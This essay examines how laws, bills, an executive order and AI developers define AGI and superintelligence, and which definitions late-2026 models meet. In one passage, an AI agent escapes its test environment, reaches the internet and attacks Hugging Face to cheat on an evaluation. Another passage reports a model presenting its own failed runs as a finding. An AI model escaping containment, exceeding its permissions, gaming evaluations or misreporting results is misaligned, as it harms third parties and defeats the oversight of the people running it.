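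Thresholds for specific dangers are also hard to apply to a system that learns quickly. Sutskever's imagined superintelligent 15-year-old would know little about viruses or computer networks at release, so it would be below every threshold, but six months later it might be above them all. Mass unemployment is even harder to cover with such thresholds, because ordinary competence at a great many jobs could cause it without any dangerous ability.

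Anthropic's policy explains that faster AI research could by itself make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. The policy's threshold for AI research therefore works as a proxy for general progress, but an imperfect one, because a model could become broadly capable without speeding up AI research much if research depended mainly on the supply of chips.

The objections suggest using a general measure to decide which models need testing, and narrow thresholds to decide what happens next. They do not justify replacing the narrow thresholds with a test for AGI, because its result would not show which safeguards to apply. California and the European Union already have something like this two-step system, with the amount of computing used in training as the general measure. A broad index of benchmark results might work better, because an efficient model that needed little computing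 would still get a high score. The index would be available only after training had begun, so a regulator would probably want a computing threshold as well. If a model that did not need testing crossed either threshold, its developer would have to run a round of tests.

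## Superintelligence in laws, bills and government orders

California and the European Union regulate advanced models without using the word "superintelligence". The word entered official use in the United States in September 2026. On September 23, two members of Congress unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, and on September 29, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term for every kind of AI.

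### The order that renamed AI

Trump's Executive Order 14434, which appears on the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) page, requires agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), which tracks how agencies are carrying out the order, quotes a further instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms.

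In a passage that Giella quotes, the order justifies the change on the grounds that today's frontier systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human ...". Yet its definition of Super Intelligence has no minimum level of capability. The term means whatever "artificial intelligence" already covers under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code.

That section covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter easily qualifies. People set its objective, which is to keep junk out of an inbox. It predicts that a message has, say, a 97 per cent chance of being junk and decides to move it, which changes a virtual environment.

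Under the statute, AI systems also take in information about an environment, turn it into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to work out options. A spam filter trained on thousands of messages that users marked as junk does all of this. A simple thermostat arguably makes decisions that influence a real environment, but it builds no model, so it probably falls outside the definition.

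The definition might even fit a spam filter, which clearly pursues objectives set by people, better than a real superintelligence. A superintelligence that chose its own goals would probably still qualify, because the statute requires only that a system *can* work towards objectives set by people, but a lawyer could argue that it does not.

The definition opens the U.S. Code's chapter on coordinating federal AI research, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), where a broad definition is useful because it keeps officials from overlooking a promising field. Congress did not write it to pick out powerful systems. Trump's order of January 2025 in the Federal Register (2025) had already given "artificial intelligence" the same meaning, so his two orders use different names for the same set of systems.

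### What the new name changes

The order has little immediate legal effect. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and that federal law covers the same technologies as before. But Wiley expects the new term to spread into procurement documents and guidance, where it could differ from the language of state laws, international standards and companies' compliance rules.

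Suppose an agency's contract requires a supplier to disclose any use of Super Intelligence. A supplier that follows the order's definition must list its spam filter, its route planner and the software that flags unusual invoices, while a supplier with identical software that follows the ordinary meaning can truthfully answer that it uses none. A contract could prevent this discrepancy by citing section 9401(3), but then the term "Super Intelligence" would add nothing.

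Agencies have changed their language unevenly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has had a web page on AI since 2017. By the day after the order, the page was called *Super intelligence* but still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on the government's AI.gov site on October 2. By October 29, the site's title was SI.gov and "AI" had disappeared from it. Giella found both terms on one State Department page, and "AI" in the names of half of the 12 projects listed in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence".

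The order's definition of superintelligence also covers every spam filter in government, so officials can no longer use the word to warn only about systems far beyond human ability. This is a bigger problem than the survival of old names, which will last for a while, because most readers will work out that the two terms mean the same thing. The White House already uses a narrower category when it wants to impose duties. If it relied on the order's definition alone, those duties would also apply to makers of spam filters. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given "frontier developers" until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

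### The definition due in November

The borrowed definition may be temporary. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to send Trump proposed legislation defining Super Intelligence, along with any changes to the statutory definition of AI. The deadline fell on November 28.

No proposal appears to have been made public by December 6, when Giella described the order's definition as the one in use. Kratsios may have met the deadline privately, because the proposal only has to go to the president. Even a published draft would have no legal force until Congress passed it.

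If Kratsios gives "Super Intelligence" the same scope that "artificial intelligence" has now, Congress would only be changing a name, though it would have to do so in every statute that mentions AI. If he limits the new term to the most capable systems, the government will need another term for the rest. The obvious choice is "artificial intelligence", which the order tells agencies not to use.

### California and Congress

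Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded within a day. In *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), his office announced an order "permanently declaring" that the state would call artificial intelligence "Artificial Intelligence". State agencies must keep the term "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government", according to the text Giella quotes. A company that sells the same scheduling program to federal and Californian agencies may therefore have to call it SI in its federal documents and AI in its state documents.

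Congress has reacted partly to the meaning of the word. On December 1 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that from next year Congress would not call AI "SI". He made an exception for a frontier language model that is "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super ...". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes Lieu as the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, a position that gives him some influence over the language Congress uses but no power to bind it. His exception restores the idea of a high standard but does not define it, and "close to" would let people use the term for systems that fall short of it.

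### A bill to ban superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would make building a superintelligence a crime, so they had to define the term. The bill's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two tests, and a system that meets either one counts as a superintelligence.

The first test covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers a system that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

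A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves it. A person could get up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. A court would apply the bill's full text, which may contain exceptions and definitions that a one-page summary leaves out. The bill did not yet have a number when Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered the launch.

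The first test is much easier to meet than the bill's title suggests. A system only needs to match people, and the summary does not specify which people. "A broad range" can also mean much less than "most". Under Genewein and colleagues' definitions, many systems that the bill would ban as superintelligence would only be AGI, or less. Roll Call describes a ban on AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains", a higher standard that leaves out systems that only match human cognition.

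The words "or tasks" make the test even broader, because a system could qualify by doing many tasks within one field. In 2020, DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari video games in a common set of tests, though it could do nothing else. A prosecutor could argue that 57 different games are a broad range of tasks, but a judge might well doubt that Congress meant to outlaw a program that only plays Atari games.

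### Does the ban cover models already on sale?

Read literally, the first test probably covers some released models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, matching or beating a paid professional on about 99 varied freelance projects. That should be enough if "a broad range of tasks" means many different tasks, but not if it means most tasks. The model would qualify even more easily if compared with typical adults, most of whom could not do an architect's or an animator's work at all.

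There are legal reasons to read the test more narrowly. The bill treats the ban on superintelligence and the pause on advanced AI as separate measures, and the pause would have less effect if the leading models were already illegal. American courts also tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and they can strike down a law too vague to give people fair warning. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology.

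A court might accept those arguments, but a company would have to decide what to do before any court ruled. On a plausible reading of the text, its main product would be illegal and its managers could go to prison. Many companies would withdraw the product. Legislators could state openly that they want this result or, if they don't, replace "a broad range" with "most" and name the people testers should compare the system with.

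One reason to set the standard somewhat low is that a ban that applied only once a system far exceeded everyone might come too late to enforce. The phrase "can easily be modified" also prevents a developer from avoiding the ban by stopping just short of the standard. But it makes a model's legal status depend on what other people can do with it. Suppose a developer releases a model that falls just below the standard, in a form anyone can download, and two years later a hobbyist finds that $500 of extra training makes it meet the standard. The developer has changed nothing, but the original model now counts as one that can easily be modified to meet the standard, and copies of it are on thousands of computers.

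The second test does not compare systems with people, so it avoids the argument about typical adults and experts. It resembles the capability thresholds in developers' safety policies, and it could apply to a narrow system that was extremely good at designing viruses. A system must be able to carry out the plan as well as write it. This ability depends on more than the model, because a thousand copies with access to a power grid could do things that one copy without internet access could not. Better defences could also mean that an unchanged system no longer meets the test.

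"Undermining" is the vaguest word in the second test. Overthrowing a government is a clear enough event, but a network of fake accounts that spreads false rumours about an election also undermines a government to some extent, and language models can already write the posts. The word alone does not require anything close to a loss of human control, but a court might, because the summary presents undermining the government as one way of disempowering humanity.

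According to Roll Call, the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. This category may cover more existing products than either test, because the capacity to deceive is common. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, regularly bluffed them. Unless the bill limits the category to serious deception, it would cover harmless programs such as Pluribus.

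### Three conditions instead of one

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already put a definition of artificial superintelligence into a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. A system must have, or be easy to modify to have, all of three characteristics:

1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad objectives.
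2. It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It could potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that might escape human control.

The second condition is so close to the first test in the 2026 bill that Sanders and Casar probably started from the earlier text. If so, they made two large changes by replacing "most" with "a broad range" and no longer requiring the conditions to occur together. A system that equalled people across many fields but could neither act alone nor alter itself would be a superintelligence under the 2026 bill. It would not be one under the 2025 bill, as long as nobody could easily add the missing abilities. A mediocre program that could rewrite its own code would not meet the 2025 definition, but the 2026 bill would apparently ban it for having a precursor characteristic.

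Because the 2025 definition requires all three conditions, it is closer to what people fear, a capable system that acts for itself and that nobody can control. But it excludes a system that is far better than people at everything and can work alone for months if that system cannot change itself. Such a system might still be dangerous, particularly if its owner told it to do harm.

The definition matters less in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would have officials study superintelligence but would not ban it. A vague definition does less harm there than in a criminal offence. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and developers that deployed an advanced model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. A model counts as "advanced" if its training used more than a set amount of computation. Superintelligence is one of the outcomes officials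 would watch for, and they would draw up options for preventing or managing it, possibly including nationalisation.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a petition called the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

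This standard is far higher than the one in either bill, because the AI must outperform all humans by a significant margin at nearly all cognitive tasks. "All humans" may mean each person separately or everyone working together, the same ambiguity as in Musk's forecast of AI smarter than humanity collectively. Even under the first reading, which is easier to meet, a system that surpassed the best person at 80 per cent of cognitive tasks would not be a superintelligence, so a company could build it without breaking the proposed prohibition.

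A petition can leave such details open, which probably helped this one. Its signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to the political strategist Steve Bannon, and would have been unlikely to agree on a list of tests. But legislators who share its aim can't simply copy its wording into a bill, because they would have to decide how many tasks count as "essentially all" and who determines that scientists have reached a consensus.

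### Superintelligence as a persistent agent

The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, uses the president's term but defines it differently. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (November 2026), Hammond complains that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from language models to spam filters. He reserves "Super Intelligence" for "highly persistent, goal-directed agents" that do better than human experts "along multiple dimensions". He adds that such agents may soon surpass humans in every cognitive domain, but his definition does not require this.

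This definition requires agency, so a superhuman question-answering system would not qualify until somebody gave it a goal and ran it in a loop. A regulator using it would therefore have to examine both the model and how each customer ran it. The definition would suit rules about what agents may do on government computers, but would be much less suitable for rules about building or selling models.

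"Multiple dimensions" could mean as few as two. A trading program that runs for months, pursues profit, and beats human experts at both speed and arithmetic might qualify, although Hammond clearly has more general systems in mind. Given this low standard, he unsurprisingly considers today's frontier models superintelligent already. He goes too far when he adds that they are superintelligent "by any commonsense definition", because the petition's definition is sensible and its "essentially all" is much more than "multiple".

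Hammond recommends that this and future administrations avoid applying the term "Super Intelligence" to just any algorithm, as the order's definition does. However, the foundation has also released a browser extension that changes "AI" to "SI" on every web page, even where "AI" refers to something like a spam filter.

### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Comparison group | Task range | Further conditions | Who decides |
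|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | None | Any prediction, recommendation or decision | Can work towards objectives people set | Each agency, with no test of capability |
| Sanders and Casar, first test | Humans, unspecified | "A broad range" | None; matching people is enough | A new federal department, then the courts |
| Sanders and Casar, second test | None | Disempowering humanity | Must be able to carry out the plan | The same |
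| Hawley and Blumenthal | Humans, unspecified | Most domains or tasks | Long autonomous work; potential to modify itself and escape control | A Department of Energy programme |
| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | A significant margin | Nobody named |
| Hammond | Human experts | "Multiple dimensions" | Persistent and goal-directed | Nobody named |

Suppose a system attempts 1,000 varied cognitive tasks. It beats every human at 600, equals a typical adult at 250, and does worse than almost anyone at the other 150. It can work alone for weeks but cannot modify itself, and nobody could easily give it that ability. The executive order would class this system as Super Intelligence, along with almost any software that learns. The system also meets Sanders and Casar's first test and Hammond's definition. It does not meet the Hawley-Blumenthal definition,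 but only because it cannot modify itself. It does not meet the Statement's definition because 600 of the 1,000 tasks is not essentially all of them.

None of these definitions helps much with a ban on *developing* superintelligence, because developers can't test a system before it exists. They can only predict what a training run will produce, and they may be wrong. A ban therefore needs something that officials can check earlier. Sanders and Casar would require companies to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment, while Hawley and Blumenthal rely on computing power. The Statement includes no such check, so lawmakers would have to choose one.

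Other members of Congress have focused on giving a government body the power to decide which models are dangerous. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious proposals under discussion in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. A regulator with that power could stop a dangerous release without first proving that the model was superintelligent.

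## Which definitions today's systems meet

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026, are the strongest publicly available AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI also have unreleased models, which produced some of the year's most impressive results. Most definitions of AGI and superintelligence require one system to have all the necessary abilities, so combining the achievements of several models would overstate what any one of them can do.

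### Three mathematical results

In September 2026 OpenAI published its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up" and give infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026). That is about 880,000 hours of running time, or 440 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, only one of which had been solved before (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). In OpenAI's proof, an outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine explains that the prize problem requires this force to be "smooth", or mathematically well behaved, which excludes the ungainly forces that mathematicians had sometimes used to make fluids behave oddly.

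How much the agents did by themselves is in dispute. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI began using the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but if Buckmaster is right, it is weaker evidence that agents can find a promising approach to a famous problem on their own.

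The second result concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions, each involving at most three true-or-false statements, the task is to decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies all of them. With 100 statements there are about 10^30 combinations. Some methods are faster than checking every combination, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time they need must still grow exponentially with the number of statements. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the hypothesis, and Genewein and colleagues list both among recent AI results. Anthropic (2026) says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, so this is the best evidence of autonomy among the three results.

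Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge and Claude found the proof together. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem, then guided Claude to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

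These results surprised expert forecasters, who, Williams reports, had given a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Williams also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series Chollet began, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on whether it succeeds and how few actions it needs. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), when the test appeared in March, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

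By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a test, and the standard one lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent (EconoTimes, 2026). In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 per cent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The newer models' scores on the standard harness come from two Mowshowitz (2026) articles, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

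| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | Under 1% | Not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | Not listed |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reaches a fair conclusion if the question is which model is better, since Fable 5.2 leads when both models use the same harness. But Burnell and colleagues would score the whole system, including the harness. By that standard, 100 per cent is a reasonable score for OpenAI's products if they use something like the adapted harness for every kind of work. The standard score is a better guide if the harness helps only with puzzles like these.

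Even the lower scores are a huge change in eight months, on a test that its makers designed to be hard to study for. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, quotes ARC Prize's finding that Astra did better than people on 96 per cent of the levels. In one game it wrote itself a compact description of the puzzle, recording which way a hub pointed and the lengths of the moving parts. This impressed Marcus, but he did not accept it as proof of AGI and expected "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks.

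### Real work and research judgement

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work support that prediction. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100 per cent would have meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. At the best average, 65 per cent, a person still had to find and fix mistakes in every piece of work.

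GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then mistakenly reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks involving judgement. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch's style, it studied many examples but still produced a cluttered graph.

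In November Hong found that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met Epoch's standard for an employee, although they had the two highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability. The test is slightly biased against AI because Epoch drops tasks that AI can already do. For example, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and now partly automates that step. AI will always fall short on a test that keeps only unsolved tasks, but the results still show that an ordinary job includes such tasks.

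*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests research judgement more directly. It asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 judgements, or 60 per cent, about once in 25 attempts. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models and published the results as *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two other new models scored close to chance.

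With so few pairs, small differences between models mean little. The experts' choices are also opinions, and the human figure of 77 per cent shows that experts often disagree. The simpler explanation for a low score is that skill at proving theorems does not bring with it a sense of which research is worth doing, although a model could in principle score badly because its judgment is better than the experts'.

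### Jagged capability

An AI system has jagged capability when it performs far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. A person who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly notice that a badly chosen output limit had ruined an experiment, but an AI system's ability to help with the proof is poor evidence that it would notice the mistake. Williams imagines a world in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

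Training probably explains part of the pattern. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so a developer can let a model make a huge number of attempts and reinforce the successful ones. Nobody has an equally reliable automatic check for whether a chart is elegant or a research question is worth a year's work. But models' strengths also differ between fields where checking is easy, so ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on 206 professional tasks but was also poor at software engineering.

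The gaps are also becoming harder to describe. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, writes that simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he reports asking Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, a task for which there were apparently no public instructions. The model worked out how to control the keys from the code of two existing apps and wrote six games that worked the first time.

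Mollick then asked the model to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced a website covering 35 major works, with scholarship that Mollick thought would have taken people months. But the first version was accurate and dull, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but identified none of them itself. Mollick wondered whether his instructions were partly at fault, which is often hard to rule out when a model seems to lack taste.

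AI abilities improve unevenly, and this jaggedness makes it difficult to give a date for "human-level" AI. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, and in late 2026 no model could replace a researcher at Epoch. If all of a system's abilities improved together, it would pass most human standards at about the same time, and the exact definition would matter little.

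Suppose a system matches people at 60 of 100 tasks, and each year developers solve a third of those that remain. It already meets a definition that requires "most" tasks. It will meet one that requires 90 per cent in four years, when about eight tasks are left, and one that requires every task in ten years, when fewer than one is left. Three forecasters who agree about this progress could therefore give dates a decade apart if each uses a different definition. The gap would be wider if the last tasks were the hardest, as seems likely.

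### The verdicts

The table applies the main definitions to the strongest systems of late 2026. One of these is the "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and described by Fletcher and Khan. An AI passes the test for a particular job if an employer decides to hire it after seeing its work, without knowing it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it passed for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

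| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI as generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | The chatbots of 2023 already met it |
| AGI as the median person, or the median skilled person, at most cognitive tasks | Undecidable as worded | Nobody has fixed the list of tasks |
| AGI as full marks in ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not yet scored | The latest published total is 57, for GPT-5 |
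| AGI in OpenAI's Charter | Not met | AI does not yet outperform people at most paid work |
| AGI as the whole range of human thought (Hassabis) | Not met | Experts still find obvious gaps quickly |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Not met | It must be more skilled than the best people at tasks such as directing a team |
| Half of jobs in the Economic Turing Test (Mann) | Not met | Models fail the standard of at least one willing employer |
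| Discoveries humans cannot make on their own (Altman, September 2025) | Undecidable as worded | Nobody can show that people would never have succeeded |
| Better than the smartest humans with AI (OpenAI, April 2026) | Undecidable as worded | It names no tasks and does not say which AI the humans may use |
| ASI as better than tens of thousands of experts (Genewein and colleagues) | Not met | It covers virtually all tasks |
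| Super Intelligence in the president's order | Met | A spam filter meets it |
| Superintelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill, first test | Probably met, read literally | It requires only human-level performance across "a broad range" |

The Charter's definition is vague, but there is enough evidence to conclude that current systems don't meet it. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, less than half, on the Remote Labor Index, even though its freelance projects can all be delivered by computer. That score also counts ties, whereas the Charter requires AI to do better than people. Including the work of cooks, builders and carers would lower the score. Weighting by pay might raise it if AI is best at well-paid work such as programming. But AI would then have to beat people at most of that work with little supervision, and the results at Epoch suggest that it does not.

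A better test of the Charter's definition would sample tasks from the whole economy. OpenAI's GDPval test aims to do something like this for office work, but EconoTimes notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and left out others, such as government and real estate. This choice is sensible for tracking progress at the frontier, but it cannot show whether AI does *most* valuable work because the sample excludes much of that work.

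Whether today's systems meet the median-person definition depends almost entirely on which tasks are chosen. They would easily pass a test of mathematics, coding and factual questions, even against skilled people, but probably not one dominated by managing projects, judging ideas and learning on the job. Mollick's own definition of AGI requires an AI to match most human experts at most of the intellectual work that people do on computers, and he says Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. He chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself, so other experts might reasonably disagree.

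Whether AI has made a discovery beyond human reach has become less certain since the Riemann proof appeared. Within hours, mathematicians learned of a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had used no AI. Williams reports that Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier and that they were still checking it in late November. If it is correct, a person solved the problem without AI at about the same time as Alpöge and Claude. The discovery would then no longer meet Altman's standard, which is a flaw in the standard because the AI would be just as capable.

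### Who says it has arrived

In February 2026, Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI or come very close to it, though he later said he meant this spiritually, not literally. In July he went further, telling the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The singularity is a supposed point at which AI overtakes people and begins to transform the world rapidly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Elon Musk agreed.

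Their remarks came shortly after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, replied that the models were still pursuing a task people had set and OpenAI had been able to shut them down. In his view, a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself.

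When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that Jakub Pachocki described the model more modestly at the same launch, as the automated research intern he had wanted. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has speculated that some commercial models may already be a kind of AGI, according to Fletcher and Khan. She cited Claude's ability to write code about as well as the company's top engineers.

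Others at frontier developers put AGI in the future. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call it "a concrete next-decade target". Their paper also lists the Navier–Stokes proof and the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they evidently do not think such results amount to AGI. Marcus rejected Brockman's claim on the day Brockman made it.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

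Better evidence would end some of these disagreements. Marcus calls the robustness of GPT-6 Astra's puzzle-solving the key question, and researchers could answer it by giving the model many unfamiliar tasks outside the test. Evidence could also settle whether AI can run a business. Fable 5.2 designed a service for Mollick that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. The model read public agendas from 201 cities and counties and estimated its chance of success at 20 to 40 per cent. Mollick stopped before it could approach any customers, so nobody knows whether the service would have earned the $20,000 a year he had asked for.

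Brockman and Mollick disagree mostly about how to use the term "AGI", and no experiment on the models could show whose usage is correct. Both regard the newest models as general and often expert, and both know that the models have faults. Brockman is willing to call such a system AGI, while Mollick calls it "almost" AGI.

Jackson and Altman disagree partly about the fact of whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had formed goals of their own, and partly about whether the definition of a singularity requires them to do so. Altman had already defined it differently in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, as a gradual change during which daily life still feels normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts this with futurist Ray Kurzweil's version, in which machines unmistakably overtake people and progress becomes impossible to predict. Almost any new capability could count as evidence for a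 gentle singularity, which makes Altman's claim very hard to disprove.

In the stricter mathematical sense, a singularity is a point at which growth becomes infinite in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues point out that exponential growth never reaches one. Only hyperbolic growth does, because its rate keeps rising. If AI's abilities doubled every year, they would be 1,024 times as great after ten years. If the first doubling took a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, there would be infinitely many doublings within two years. No physical process can continue like that, and growth normally slows long before the end. But researchers could look for the early stages by checking whether each doubling takes less time than the one before. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is a first piece of evidence, though a single acceleration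 does not establish the pattern, since the rate could also rise once and then settle.

### Do companies move the definitions?

Fletcher and Khan call developers' definitions of AGI "political instruments". They argue that each company's wording draws attention to particular abilities, makes its business model look legitimate, and influences what proof regulators or investors can demand. For example, a definition based on paid work suits a company that sells to employers. They also suggest that tying a contract to AGI may reward delay and ambiguity.

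OpenAI's record partly fits this charge. Its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft gave it a financial reason to declare AGI early, subject to an expert panel's approval. But Altman said that his February claim was not literal. Brockman made his claim in September, five months after the companies had dropped the clause that gave the word contractual effect. OpenAI seems to have been most willing to use the word when nobody was responsible for checking the claim. An innocent explanation is that GPT-6 Astra was much stronger than any model OpenAI had in February.

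The charge about fundraising is harder to prove. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars benefits if investors believe AGI is close, but its managers may believe it too. Regulation creates the opposite incentive. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, managers could go to prison for building a superintelligence, so a developer's lawyers would argue for a definition that is very hard to meet, even if its advertisements implied an easy one. These incentives are good reasons to be suspicious when a definition changes, but they do not show why a particular company changed it.

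People other than developers also have an interest in which definitions today's systems meet. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk argued that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. Few researchers would have agreed, but a ruling in his favour could have put the model outside Microsoft's licence. Critics of AI can also raise their standards each time a system meets the old ones, as many people did after computers mastered chess.

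A company could respond to the criticism by committing to a definition, a test and an outside judge before it knows the result. OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher was a step in that direction until the company softened the goal.

### Is AGI a useful milestone?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even a fixed definition would not help much. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that AI will not suddenly change the economy or create new dangers by reaching a particular level of capability. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. A general-purpose technology takes effect much more slowly, because companies have to build products around it, reorganise work and win customers' trust. A developer's announcement of AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no particular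 reason to act differently right away.

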